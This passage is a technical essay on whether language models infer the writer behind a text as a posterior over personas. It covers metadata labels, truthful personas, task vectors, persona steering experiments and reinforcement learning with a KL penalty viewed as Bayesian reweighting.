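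A network can therefore model new speakers by combining traits it already knows. Twenty independent traits with two values each give more than a million combinations, and a few thousand writers could show a network every trait many times without showing it most of those combinations. Suppose one person in ten is devout, one in a thousand is a chemist and one in twenty is sarcastic. If the traits are independent, a devout, sarcastic chemist has a prior of 1 in 200,000, a deficit of 12.2 nats. About fifteen sentences as informative as the prankster's would make up that deficit.

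This works only if the network has learned the traits separately. The networks that Xie and colleagues trained on five artificial concepts failed on new ones, and Elmoznino and colleagues also report that current in-context learners can fail to generalise to new tasks. In *Learning to Learn a Language*, no two training sequences share a language, so memorising particular languages doesn't help and the network has to learn what the whole range is like. Ordinary pretraining text lies between these two cases, because it contains a lot by some writers and very little by most.

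The known speaker who most resembles a stranger on one subject may also be a poor guide to what the stranger will say about another, as the most similar agent sometimes was in Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic experiments.

### Sentences that depend on each other

The expert's 5% error rate is an average over everything the expert writes. Suppose nine in ten of the expert's documents are about familiar subjects, where 2% of sentences are wrong, and one in ten is about an unfamiliar subject, where 32% are. The average is still 5%, but the errors cluster in the documents about unfamiliar subjects. The prankster, by contrast, is wrong half the time on every subject.

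Consider a text of ten sentences with four errors. Someone who treats the sentences as independent, each wrong with a probability of 5% if the expert is writing, multiplies the odds on the prankster by 213. This raises the probability from 10% to 96%. The correct calculation averages over the two kinds of document:

p(text | expert) = 0.9 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98⁶ + 0.1 × 0.32⁴ × 0.68⁶ = 0.000104

The prankster would write the same text with probability 0.5¹⁰ = 0.000977, only 9.4 times as high. The posterior probability is then 51%. The four errors are good evidence that something is wrong, but an expert writing about an unfamiliar subject could account for them almost as well as a prankster could.

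Multiplying the average evidence per sentence by the number of sentences will usually overestimate how fast a real model should identify a speaker, because documents stick to one subject, mood and purpose. A perfect predictor of the pretraining text would account for this. After two errors, it would already assign more probability to the subject being unfamiliar to the speaker, so it would treat a third error as weaker evidence about who is speaking.

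### Labels that name the source

Pretraining text sometimes identifies its speaker or source. Newspaper articles have bylines, forum posts have usernames, and a web address at the top of a page helps predict what follows. Castillo and colleagues illustrate the effect of such labels with a corpus that mixes Wikipedia and Reddit. Without a label, a model has to infer the source from the context, so a few sentences in the style of Reddit could shift it into a "Reddit mode". If the model receives the source as an input, the style of the context no longer affects what the model takes the source to be. A network that always had labels during training would therefore not need to learn to infer the source from the text.

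Gao and colleagues tested this by putting the address of the source site, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of training. For the last 10%, they used the documents alone. They trained the network to predict the documents but not the addresses. The 1.6-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7% on ten tests without addresses, compared with 55.7% for ordinary training on the same amount of text. Ordinary training needed 50% more text to reach 56.7%. When the researchers kept the addresses until the end of training, the average fell to 50.3%, as we'd expect if the network had come to depend on them. They ran each experiment only once, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

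The addresses helped just as much when each one was replaced with a random string. Such a string has no meaning, so the network can use it only to identify which documents come from the same site. Endings such as "org", which group documents much more coarsely, helped less. This suggests that the text is structured by source in a way that a network can use, although a website usually has many writers instead of a single speaker.

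A label also works as evidence when it is false. Gao and colleagues put different web addresses before general-knowledge questions from the CommonsenseQA test. The model answered 54.7% correctly with no address, 60.9% after the address of a trivia site and 53.6% after the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. None of the questions came from either site. Anyone who can write a label can mislead a model that has learned to rely on labels, and the tags that mark turns in a chat are also labels.

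Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, tested how labels affect inference, using artificial data. Each document came from one of 32 grammars, which differed in five two-way choices. In half the training documents, a label revealed none, one, three or all five of the choices. The researchers then gave the trained networks the beginnings of unlabelled documents and counted how many of the completed documents were grammatical.

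| Choices the label revealed | 5-token prompt | 10-token prompt | 25-token prompt | 50-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| One | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| Three | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
| Five | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

Linear classifiers trained on the networks' internal states showed a similar pattern. After five tokens, they identified the grammar barely better than chance in networks trained with three or five choices revealed. After 50 or 100 tokens, most of the gap had closed. Higuchi and colleagues explain this by splitting prediction into inferring the label from the text and predicting the text given the label. Labels in training make the second part easier to learn and the first part harder. With a long prompt the label is obvious, so the network benefits from better prediction given the label without being held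 back by its difficulty in inferring the label.

One result is hard to reconcile with this explanation. The networks predicted the next token of unlabelled documents equally well at every position, including the fifth, where the average loss was 0.8867 after training without labels and 0.8866 after training with full labels. A network that was much worse at inferring the grammar should have predicted worse, unless the grammar hardly affects the next token there. The completion test may also measure more than inference, since even the network trained without labels never completed a document grammatically from a single token.

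Prompt length also matters in experiments on real text. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) found in *URLs Help, Topics Guide* that web addresses speed up training but improve later test results only with longer prompts. Gao and colleagues put five worked examples in their main test prompts, which may be why they saw a benefit. They also got good results with topics that a language model wrote for each document, such as "technology leader biography", while Fan and colleagues got no faster training from quality scores or from labels for topic and format. This may be because the topics Gao and colleagues used were more detailed. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that only fine-grained labels speed up training, and that combining a web address with a fine-grained quality score brings no additional benefit.

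The label's value is clearer when it is also available at test time. *MAPLE* (2026) reports that information about where a text comes from improved one model's predictions on test sets from every continent. Some developers now use labels in large models. According to *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), each training example for that model began with its content type, language, domain and source. For roughly the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the model was also trained to predict these labels. Because the labels came before the text, predicting them taught the model a prior over sources, meaning how common each kind is, but gave it no direct practice at inferring the source from the text.

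Some ordinary web pages name their author and others don't. Gao and colleagues also trained a model on such a mixture, with web addresses on 90% of documents throughout training, and it averaged 56.4% on the tests without addresses. So a network can learn to use labels and still perform well without them.

### Traits that cluster across authors

A network can predict a new speaker only if traits go together in the pretraining text. Joshi and colleagues proposed in 2023 that truthfulness is one of these traits. They asked how a network could distinguish truth from falsehood when nobody had marked the training text as true or false. If it repeated the most common claim, it would be wrong wherever a misconception is popular. Their answer was that truthful writers resemble each other, perhaps in their formal style or in the facts they agree on. A network can learn this truthful persona and apply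 it to subjects on which it has seen few of those writers. It couldn't learn the persona if truthful writers had nothing in common besides being truthful.

Their first test used Alpaca, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions. They gave it questions from TruthfulQA and trained a linear classifier to predict from the model's internal state, before it answered, whether its answer would be truthful. The classifier reached an F1 score (which combines two kinds of error) of about 65%, above random guessing. Its score rose as the model processed more of the question. Topic alone doesn't explain the result, because the classifier also beat random guessing within five of the six largest question categories. But a question's wording can also reveal that it rests on a misconception, so the classifier may have detected trick questions as much as an inferred speaker.

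Fine-tuning gave stronger evidence. Joshi and colleagues found that training a model on true answers made it more truthful, even in categories of question left out of training. Training on false answers lowered the share of truthful answers to unrelated questions from 39% to 10%. A quarter of the usual training examples worked as well as the full set. This is easier to understand if the model already had a truthful persona and training only had to select it.

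Joshi and colleagues could test their claim about the pretraining text only in their experiments with artificial arithmetic, where they controlled which agents were truthful about what. When a network's training data contained a group of consistently truthful agents, classifiers were better at predicting whether the network would answer truthfully. In a network trained on such data, other classifiers could recover both the true and the false answer to an equation, whichever agent was answering. This suggests that the network computed both answers and then chose between them according to the agent. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that true and false answers were equally easy to compute in this setting, which may not hold for real text.

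Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) showed in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that a network can learn to recognise an unreliable source from its errors alone, without cues from style. They trained small networks on pairs of statements, such as a country's capital followed by a politician's nationality. With probability ρ both statements were true, and otherwise both answers were random. A network that distinguishes the two kinds of pair reduces its average loss on the second answer by the entropy of ρ, which is 0.69 nats if half the pairs are true but only 0.056 nats if 99% are. Even at 99%, a one-layer network learned to separate true from false pairs, though this took about 7,500 training steps, compared with under 1,000 to memorise the facts.

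Whether falsehoods cluster in real documents is less certain. Ravfogel and colleagues found that 2.1% of events in a collection of 2,913 news articles were labelled certainly false. Two events from the same article both had this label about twice as often as chance would predict. However, "certainly false" in this labelling scheme usually means that the text says the event didn't happen, as in "the bridge did not collapse". The result may therefore show that denials cluster, not that errors do. Even if errors do cluster, the cause could be the subject rather than an unreliable writer, since some subjects attract more errors than others.

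Another test used Llama-3-8B, an ordinary pretrained model, and sentences about which languages people speak. Putting two false sentences before a question, instead of two true ones, made the correct answer 4.55 times less likely. A mixture over reliable and unreliable speakers predicts a drop like this, but so does a simpler account in which the model detects that this particular list pairs people with arbitrary languages. The test also used only one type of fact.

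Errors may also have to be consistent before a network learns them as well as it learns the truth. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small networks on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov scored each network by dividing the probability it gave the correct solution by the total it gave that solution and every error the data generator could have made. A network that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%. When the errors were random, the largest network in this experiment, with 86 million parameters, scored 59.0%. When every error of a given type followed the same false rule, it scored 48.8%, or 49.3% on problems where the two solutions were equally long.

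But another single false rule, which changed only the first multiplication in a problem, left the correct solution ahead, with 55.6%. In larger networks, with up to 3 billion parameters, the correct share fell from 55% to 43% when the network could learn which wrong answer would appear in the data. Krestnikov also shows that a common test for a preference for truth is misleading because it compares the correct solution with a single wrong one. Random errors lose that comparison partly because their probability is split among many forms. On that test, the 86-million-parameter network seemed to favor the truth 87% of the time.

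These networks are small and the subject is narrow, but the results fit a mixture of personas better than a general preference for truth. A group of writers who share one mistaken doctrine is about as predictable as a group of careful writers, so a network can learn a persona for either. Each persona's starting weight would then depend mainly on how much its group has written.

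## Whether trained networks carry a posterior over speakers

Pretraining text may contain groups of writers with consistent habits, but a network trained on it could still predict well without inferring who is writing. The second premise, that networks approximate the posterior predictive, has a weaker and a stronger version. In the weaker version, the network's predictions match those of an ideal reader who assigns a probability to each possible speaker. In the stronger version, the network also represents these speaker probabilities internally, so a researcher can read them from its activations and change its predictions by altering them. A proper test of either version requires the ideal reader's speaker probabilities, which researchers can calculate only for data they have generated themselves.

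### Dice, regression and Markov chains

In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong trained small transformers on three kinds of sequence. The first consisted of rolls of a single biased die. The second alternated between the inputs and outputs of a noisy linear rule, as in regression. The third came from a Markov chain, where the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. The latent variable, or *task*, was the die, the rule or the chain's transition table. It stayed the same throughout a sequence, as the writer does throughout a column, and the sequence contained no label for it.

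Suppose three equally common dice show a six with probability 1/2, 1/6 and 1/10. After two sixes in a row, Bayes' rule gives them weights of 0.87, 0.10 and 0.03.

Yan and colleagues looked for such weights in the network's *hidden state*, the list of numbers that it holds at each position after a given layer. They averaged the hidden states late in many long sequences from each task, then subtracted the average over all tasks. The result is the *task vector* θ_k, the part of the hidden state that depends on task k once the network has seen plenty of evidence. With three tasks, the task vectors form the corners of a triangle. If the network stores a posterior, its hidden state should start inside the triangle and move towards the correct corner as evidence comes in:

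h_t ≈ μ_t + Σ_k β_k θ_k + ν

Here μ_t is the average hidden state at position t, and ν depends only on the current symbol. The coefficients β_k are never negative and add to one, so the sum is a *convex combination*, or weighted average, of the task vectors. After the two sixes, the coefficients should be 0.87, 0.10 and 0.03. The researchers split this prediction into four properties and tested each with three tasks.

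| Property | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| P0 | In long contexts, the task and the current symbol determine the hidden state | They left at most 8.4% of the variance unexplained in any layer |
| P1 | The contributions of the task and the current symbol simply add up | True in most layers, but not in the last layers for Markov chains |
| P2 | In shorter contexts, the hidden state contains a convex combination of task vectors | A close fit in most layers, falling to R² = 0.52 in the last layer for Markov chains |
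| P3 | The coefficients of that combination match the exact posterior | They followed it closely in all three experiments |

The last layers differ because their hidden state has to become a prediction of the next symbol. For Markov chains, accounting for the network's output removed almost all of the departure from P1.

To test whether the network uses the pattern in its hidden states, Yan and colleagues replaced the task part of the hidden state with a randomly chosen combination of task vectors. They then compared the output with what an ideal reader would predict if it gave the tasks the same weights. The KL divergence between the output and this prediction fell from 0.11 to 0.03 for dice and from 0.23 to 0.06 for Markov chains. When they assigned the corners of the triangle to the wrong tasks, it stayed between 0.14 and 0.20. They also proved that, under some further conditions, two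 more transformer blocks are enough to turn a hidden state with these properties into approximately the Bayesian prediction. The proof shows that a transformer can do this, and the replacement experiment is evidence that the trained networks did something similar.

Shai and colleagues had already found posteriors in hidden states for a simpler case. In 2024, they fitted a linear map from a transformer's hidden states to the exact posteriors over the states of a single hidden Markov model, and called these posteriors *belief states*. The Markov model's state changes from one token to the next. The experiments with dice and chains extended the idea to a variable that stays fixed for a whole sequence, as the speaker does in the simplest mixture.

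### Tasks the network hasn't memorised

An ideal reader who meets a writer outside the mixture settles on the nearest known one. Trained networks can do better. Yan and colleagues also trained networks on data in which three common tasks supplied 90% of the sequences and up to 1,024 rare tasks shared the other 10%, then tested them on new tasks. Networks trained with few rare tasks behaved like a reader with a posterior over the training tasks, while those trained with many relied on statistics of the current sequence, such as how often each face of the die had come up.

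Raventós and colleagues reported a similar threshold of task diversity for regression in 2023. They described in-context learning above it as non-Bayesian, meaning that the network no longer follows the posterior over its training tasks. But a network that counts faces still predicts much like a Bayesian reader who considers every possible die equally likely before the first roll, so we can also describe the change as a switch to a broader prior.

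The amount of data per task seems to matter more than the number of tasks. In the Markov-chain experiment, the switch came at about 150 rare tasks in the standard network and at nearly 400 in one four times as wide. But when the researchers held each rare task's share of the training data fixed as the number of rare tasks grew, the networks kept following the posterior over known tasks up to 256 rare tasks, the most this setup could test. If language models behave similarly, they may recognise a columnist who wrote thousands of pages as a particular person, but use a more general method to adapt to someone who wrote a single page. A posterior over individual speakers would then describe the models' behaviour well only for the most prolific writers.

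The two methods also used different parts of the hidden state. On new tasks, the hidden states of networks trained on many rare tasks were nearly perpendicular to the space containing the task vectors. The researchers suppressed each part in turn and measured how much of the benefit of context the network lost.

| Data | Part suppressed | Benefit lost on common tasks | Benefit lost on new tasks |
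|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | Task vectors | 211% | 12% |
| Dice | Separate subspace | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | Task vectors | 132% | 13% |
| Markov chains | Separate subspace | 2% | 100% |
| Regression | Task vectors | 84% | −1% |
| Regression | Separate subspace | 3% | 85% |

A loss above 100% means that the network predicted worse than it would have with no benefit from context. This can happen because the researchers subtracted more than the whole of each component. Suppressing random directions instead removed only about 2–3% of that benefit on new tasks. So one network can both recognise familiar sources and adapt to unfamiliar ones, and a test that uses only familiar sources will not detect the adaptation.

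### When a summary isn't enough

The properties failed in a fourth experiment, where the latent variable was a balanced string of 20 brackets (a *Dyck word*), one of 16,796 such strings. Yan and colleagues placed its brackets, in order, among random symbols and trained a transformer on these sequences. The transformer reached nearly the lowest possible loss, but its hidden states didn't have the structure that P0 requires. At positions where a bracket had to match one much earlier, the last three brackets explained almost none of the variation in the hidden state.

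The network had stored the entire series of brackets so far. This series left only about 3% of the variation unexplained, while the number of brackets still open left 58–84% unexplained. If all the strings are equally likely, predicting the next bracket ideally requires only the number still open and the number still to come. The network therefore kept more than it needed, and it predicted almost as an ideal reader would even though it had no tidy set of task vectors. So the weaker version of the premise can hold when this form of the stronger version doesn't.

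Limited memory alone doesn't cause the failure. When the next symbol in a chain depended on up to ten earlier ones, the properties held once the researchers took those ten symbols into account. But people's writing often has longer dependencies. A witness's answer on page 200 of a trial transcript may depend on a specific lie on page 10, which a summary of the witness's character wouldn't contain.

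### Players and authors

In chess, a player's skill is a latent variable that researchers can measure. Weak and strong players often move differently in the same position, so a network should predict real games better if it tracks how well each side has played. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024), Karvonen took a model that predicts the next character in a game's record and trained a linear classifier on its internal state to tell whether a player's Elo rating, the standard measure of chess skill, was below 1550 or above 2050. The classifier did significantly better than the same kind of classifier applied to a network with random weights.

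That comparison was needed because some of the information is available without any learned estimate of skill. When Karvonen tried to predict exact ratings from the random network, the average error was only 215 points, since most of the players had similar ratings. The trained network's better classification supports the idea that it learned to estimate skill by training to predict moves. It doesn't show that the estimate is a posterior, which would also have to represent uncertainty accurately.

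Language models can also identify authors. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), models named an author for 12% of academic papers from topic keywords alone, 53% from the title and abstract, and 76% from the full text. Knowing who works on a topic therefore explains only a small part of their success. Papers often cite their authors' earlier work, but the models could still name writers without this clue. Identifying one particular person was harder. Across all 120 papers, including those that a detector labelled as wholly or partly AI-written, the models named the senior author of 35% from the full text.

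*One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2025) studied a task closer to predicting what an author will write next than to naming the author on request. It used a language model's token probabilities to measure how well the style of one text transfers to another, without training the model to recognise authors. This method was much better at deciding whether two texts have the same author than prompting models of similar size for an answer, and it improved with larger models. If a model carries a mixture over speakers, an author's first text should make the second easier to predict. But shared vocabulary and punctuation habits could produce the same effect without the model representing anything else about the writer.

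Language models can hold information about a writer even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) examined the running memory that some language models update as they process text. A predictor trained on values from this memory, without access to the text, estimated the ages of 300 authors with an average error of 6.6 years, compared with 11.3 years for always guessing the median age. It was tested on authors it hadn't seen in training, so it couldn't rely on recognising individuals. As with Andreas's classifier for author types, this result shows that the information is present, but not how the model uses it.

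*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) measures a model's surprise, −log p for each token, as it reads back text it wrote in character. Surprise was low from the start when the prompt named the character. Without the name, the opening tokens were much more surprising, but average surprise fell towards the level of the named condition over the next several dozen tokens. The paper interprets this as the model moving from the Assistant to the character as evidence accumulates, but calls the interpretation speculative.

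A mixture's extra log loss has a limit that depends only on the prior, which allows a more precise prediction about this curve. If the model without the character prompt gives the character a prior weight of one in a thousand, the extra surprise can average at most 0.69 nats per token over the first ten tokens and 0.14 over the first fifty. The extra surprise would also fall if the model were only picking up the character's vocabulary, but it wouldn't have to stay within that limit.

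### Yes-or-no questions about a persona

Bigelow and colleagues measured the change in a model's apparent belief much more finely. They used personas defined by a trait or view, such as narcissism, psychopathy or the view that life has no meaning. Each persona had a list of 1,000 statements and would accept exactly half of them, so always answering "yes" would match the persona only half the time.

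The researchers laid out each prompt as a chat with up to 128 questions, each asking whether a statement was something the model would say, and filled in the persona's answers. They then added one more question and measured the probability that the model assigned to the persona's answer. They mainly tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and repeated the tests on Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

The experiment also varied the model's activations through *steering*. To find a direction for each persona, the researchers took the average activations for answers that matched it and subtracted the average for answers that didn't. They then added m times this direction to the hidden state at one layer while the model read the prompt. Their formula for the log odds on the persona after N examples is

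log odds = a m + b + γ N^(1−α)

The constant b is the log prior odds without steering, and a converts the steering strength m into log odds. The constant γ sets how much evidence the examples provide, and α discounts later examples. When α = 0, every example adds the same amount, as in the ordinary log-odds rule for independent evidence. When α = 0.5, the evidence grows as the square root of N, so if γ = 1, the first example adds 1 nat, the second adds 0.41 and the thirty-sixth adds 0.08.

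The discount comes from earlier observations of language models, in which the loss on the n-th example falls roughly as a power of n. Adding up terms proportional to n^(−α) gives a total that grows approximately as N^(1−α). When the log odds reach zero, the persona and its alternative are equally likely. Solving for N gives the *crossover point*, the number of examples after which the persona is the more likely of the two:

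N* = [−(a m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

With the illustrative values b = −6 and γ = 1, the persona starts with a probability of about 0.25%. To show how much the discount matters, the table gives the number of examples that bring the persona to even odds.

| Discount α | No steering | Steering adds 2 to the log odds | Steering subtracts 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.25 | 11 | 6 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 36 | 16 | 64 |

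Without steering, a discount of 0.5 moves the crossover from 6 examples to 36. It also makes the crossover much more sensitive to steering, because any evidence that the steering doesn't supply has to come from later, weaker examples.

The formula fitted the measurements well. For Llama-3.1-8B, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's behavior at steering strengths left out of the fit, and 0.97 with the crossover points. For Qwen, the correlations were 0.98 for behavior and 0.91 for crossover points, and for Gemma both were 0.97. The correlation was also 0.98 for Llama-3.1-70B, although that model matched the personas after only a few examples. For traits that the model already tended to express, such as an interest in science, the correlation was lower, at 0.87.

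Steering followed the formula only within a limited range. When Bigelow and colleagues made the steering too strong, the model's answers went to chance, even after many examples. For some models, including Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect at any strength.

### What the fit can't show

The formula has four adjustable parameters, which set an S-shaped curve's starting level, speed, curvature and response to steering. The researchers fitted them separately for each persona and model. In each test, they left out a few neighbouring steering strengths but fitted the formula to others for the same persona, with the same numbers of examples. The high correlations therefore show that the formula interpolates well between steering strengths, but not that parameters fitted to one persona would work for another.

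The fit also used averages over 100 random sets of examples. An average probability of 0.5 could mean that the model was undecided every time, or that it was sure of the persona in half the prompts and sure of the alternative in the rest. The formula treats these two cases alike. Bigelow and colleagues report that the formula describes averages better than individual responses.

The formula has only two hypotheses, the target persona and everything else. A model that had been given many narcissistic answers might have moved towards a narcissist, a boastful salesman or someone who says unpleasant things about everything. The test questions came from the same list as the examples, so they couldn't distinguish between these possibilities. The formula also equates the probability of the persona's answer with the probability of the persona, although other speakers would sometimes give the same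 answer.

Grouping all the alternatives together makes the discount harder to interpret. Suppose the persona always gives the same answer, and the alternative speakers' chances of giving that answer are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A randomly chosen alternative then matches the persona N times in a row with probability 1/(N + 1), so the evidence for the persona is log(N + 1), which is 1.9 nats after six examples and only 3.6 after 36. The evidence grows more slowly because the early answers rule out the speakers who differ most from the persona, and the rest are harder to tell apart from it. An ideal Bayesian reader would therefore show diminishing returns too, so a positive α doesn't by itself show a departure from Bayes' rule.

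Bigelow and colleagues describe steering as a change in the prior because it shifts the log odds by the same amount whatever the context. Evidence present in every prompt would have the same effect, and the measurements can't distinguish the two explanations. The experiment also measures how a model responds to answers it was given, not answers it wrote. If the model had answered for itself, an unlikely persona would rarely have produced the long runs of matching answers that moved the log odds. Because the models were chat models, the starting weights already include the effects of training after pretraining.

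Other tests of updating in language models have been less favourable. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) checked whether models' beliefs were consistent with each other and whether they matched independently calculated posteriors. The models generally violated Bayes' rule across different scenarios. This is strong evidence against treating a language model as a good Bayesian reasoner about whatever it reads, but weaker evidence against it carrying a posterior over speakers, because a perfect predictor of human writing would reproduce people's mistakes in probability problems even while its own uncertainty about who was writing followed Bayes' rule exactly.

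### Personas in the hidden state

Yan and colleagues repeated the persona experiment by looking inside the model. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a list of first-person statements that fitted one persona, followed by a line introducing another statement. They took the hidden state at the end of that line and expressed it as a combination of three persona vectors, for psychopathy, interest in science and agreeableness. These were the three most distinct of the five personas they had measured. The coefficients had to add up to one but could be negative. For lists of psychopathy statements, they were:

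| Statements read | Psychopathy | Interest in science | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| 16 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| 128 | 0.95 | −0.02 | 0.07 |

The final coefficient on the correct persona averaged 0.96 across the three personas, and was almost the same for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Yan and colleagues point out that nobody knows the true posterior for these prompts, so the result is qualitative evidence and not a test of P3. They also haven't yet tried varying the persona coefficients to see whether the model's output changes accordingly.

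The two ends of the table are less informative than they look. With no statements, the three prompts are identical, so the method gives each persona exactly one third whatever the model's prior is. The persona vectors come from hidden states after 128 statements, so a new list of 128 statements from the same persona should end up close to its vector. The informative results are those in between, where the correct persona's coefficient rises surprisingly slowly. If each statement were only one and a half times as likely from the correct persona as from either of the others, an ideal reader who treated the statements as independent would give that persona a probability of 0.72 after four statements and over 0.99 after sixteen. The measured coefficients were 0.50 after four and 0.60 after sixteen.

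Mixed lists are even harder to reconcile with P3. In lists of 32 that combined psychopathy and science statements, the psychopathy coefficient rose almost linearly with the share of psychopathy statements. A posterior over speakers who each wrote an entire list would change abruptly near the halfway point and would already be close to certainty with 24 statements of one kind and 8 of the other.

The coefficients may measure evidence instead of probability. In the log-odds rule, evidence is proportional to the number of statements on each side, which would explain the straight line. Bigelow and colleagues assume that a position along a persona's direction corresponds to log odds, whereas P3 requires it to correspond to the posterior probability. In another experiment, with yes-or-no questions, Yan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between the persona coefficient and the log odds of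 the model's answers, which also fits this explanation.

Another possibility is that the hidden state contains something like an average of the statements, which later layers use to make a prediction. Yan and colleagues note that a single attention layer could compute such a summary, and in Qwen the pattern was clearest after the first layer. The network could use this summary to compute a posterior, but finding it in an early layer doesn't show that the network does so.

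Pretrained models give clearer results for simple tasks than for personas. After four examples of a task, such as translating a word into French or giving its opposite, the largest coefficient identified the right task out of five at least 97% of the time in all 12 models tested. After one example, its accuracy was near chance, although an ideal reader should be almost certain of the task after seeing a pair such as "run" and "ran". Here too, the coefficients seem to lag behind the evidence in the text.

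### Copying and gradient descent

Some of these results may not require inference about a source. In the weighted vote that Han and colleagues propose, the network compares the new input x with each example input x_i and copies the outputs y_i of the most similar ones:

prediction = Σ_i K(x, x_i) y_i / Σ_i K(x, x_i)

where K measures similarity. They tested this on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, as it judged whether film reviews were positive. Using the attention weights of a single part of the network to average the example labels, they could reproduce up to 89.2% of the model's answers. A model could answer persona questions in the same way, by accepting a new boast because it resembles boasts with a "yes" beside them. Other researchers have shown how a transformer's layers could carry out *gradient descent* on the examples, fitting a small temporary model to them while the weights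 stay fixed. Han and colleagues object that these constructions mostly cover linear problems with very short inputs, which are far from ordinary language. Neither account necessarily conflicts with the Bayesian one, since a weighted vote can approximate a Bayesian prediction and gradient descent on a linear problem can arrive at one.

The accounts differ most when a question is unlike any of the examples. For instance, someone who has boasted about their career for three pages might be asked whether they return library books on time. Copying from similar questions gives little guidance here, but a posterior over personas still predicts an answer from the traits that occur together in the training text. The networks that Joshi and colleagues trained on arithmetic extended traits in this way, but only for agents named in the text.

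## Whether fine-tuning only changes the weights on speakers

Most of the persona experiments above used chat models, so fine-tuning had already changed the starting weights on their speakers. According to the third premise, fine-tuning changes only those weights. A base model can write as a helpful assistant, a bored one or a malicious one. Fine-tuning would make the helpful one much more likely without changing what any of them would say. If so, a chat model could say only what some speaker in its base model would have said, and the unwanted speakers would all remain, with less weight.

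### The persona selection model

According to the *persona selection model* of Marks and colleagues, a network learns during pretraining to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Further training then refines its model of one persona, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished system behaves. To predict the effect of a training example, they ask what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt, and they expect training to make the Assistant more like that character.

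They also describe a stricter view, in which fine-tuning is conditioning. Each training example, a prompt x_i with an answer y_i, is evidence about the speaker, and training changes the weights as Bayes' rule would:

new weight on s ∝ p(s) × p(y_1 | x_1, s) × … × p(y_n | x_n, s)

This is the third premise written as a formula. Marks and colleagues consider it somewhat too strong for the evidence. They think the looser model, in which training can also change the Assistant's character, is a useful guide to how these systems behave, but they are unsure how complete it is.

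The two views differ when no speaker the model knows would write like the training examples. The third writer, for example, is wrong in 20% of sentences. A model that knows only the expert and the prankster, and conditions on enough of this writer's sentences, settles on the expert and then makes errors in 5% of its own sentences. Ordinary supervised training keeps adjusting the model until its probabilities match the examples, so with enough training it will make errors in 20% of its sentences, which adds a speaker that conditioning could not have selected.

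### Reinforcement learning on a mixture

In reinforcement learning, the model has no examples to match, only a reward r(x) for each reply x that it writes. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, analysed a common recipe for chat models, which subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model π_0:

J(π) = E_π[r(x)] − β KL(π ‖ π_0)

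The first term is the average reward under the new distribution π, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Both terms are averages over replies drawn from π, so we can combine them:

J(π) = −β E_π[log π(x) − log(π_0(x) exp(r(x)/β))]

Let Z be the sum of π_0(x) exp(r(x)/β) over all replies, and let π*(x) = π_0(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z. The objective then becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

Only the second term depends on π, and it is largest when the divergence is zero, so the optimum is π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof. The formula for π* has the form of Bayes' rule, with π_0 as the prior and exp(r(x)/β) as the evidence from the reward.

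That prior is over replies, however, while the third premise concerns speakers. To see what happens to the speakers, we write the starting model as a mixture, π_0(x) = Σ_s w_s p_s(x), and substitute it into π*:

π*(x) = Σ_s (w_s Z_s / Z) × (p_s(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z_s)

where Z_s is the average of exp(r(x)/β) over the replies that speaker s would write. The first factor is the speaker's new weight, which has grown or shrunk in proportion to Z_s. The second is the speaker's new distribution, which training has tilted towards replies with a high reward.

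For example, suppose two speakers have equal weights, and the first is helpful in 80% of replies and the second in 20%. A helpful reply earns a reward of 1 and any other reply earns 0. With β = 0.5, a helpful reply counts exp(2) ≈ 7.39 times as much as before.

| | First speaker | Second speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Weight before training | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Helpful replies before training | 80% | 20% |
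| Average of exp(r/β) | 6.11 | 2.28 |
| Weight after training | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Helpful replies after training | 97% | 65% |

The overall share of helpful replies rises from 50% to 88%. If the weights had changed but the speakers hadn't, it would have risen only to 64%. No choice of weights could have raised it above 80%, the better speaker's original rate.

The tilt disappears only if all the replies a given speaker might write earn the same reward. If two speakers could both write a certain reply, then all the replies either might write must earn the same reward. In a mixture where any speaker could write any reply, pure reweighting would therefore require a constant reward, which would change nothing.

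Fine-tuning does preserve one part of the original mixture, the posterior p(s | x) over who wrote a finished reply. The factor exp(r(x)/β) is the same for every speaker, so it cancels, and the posterior is the same under π* as under π_0. In the example, training makes unhelpful replies rarer, but an unhelpful reply still gives the second speaker a weight of 0.80, as it did before training.

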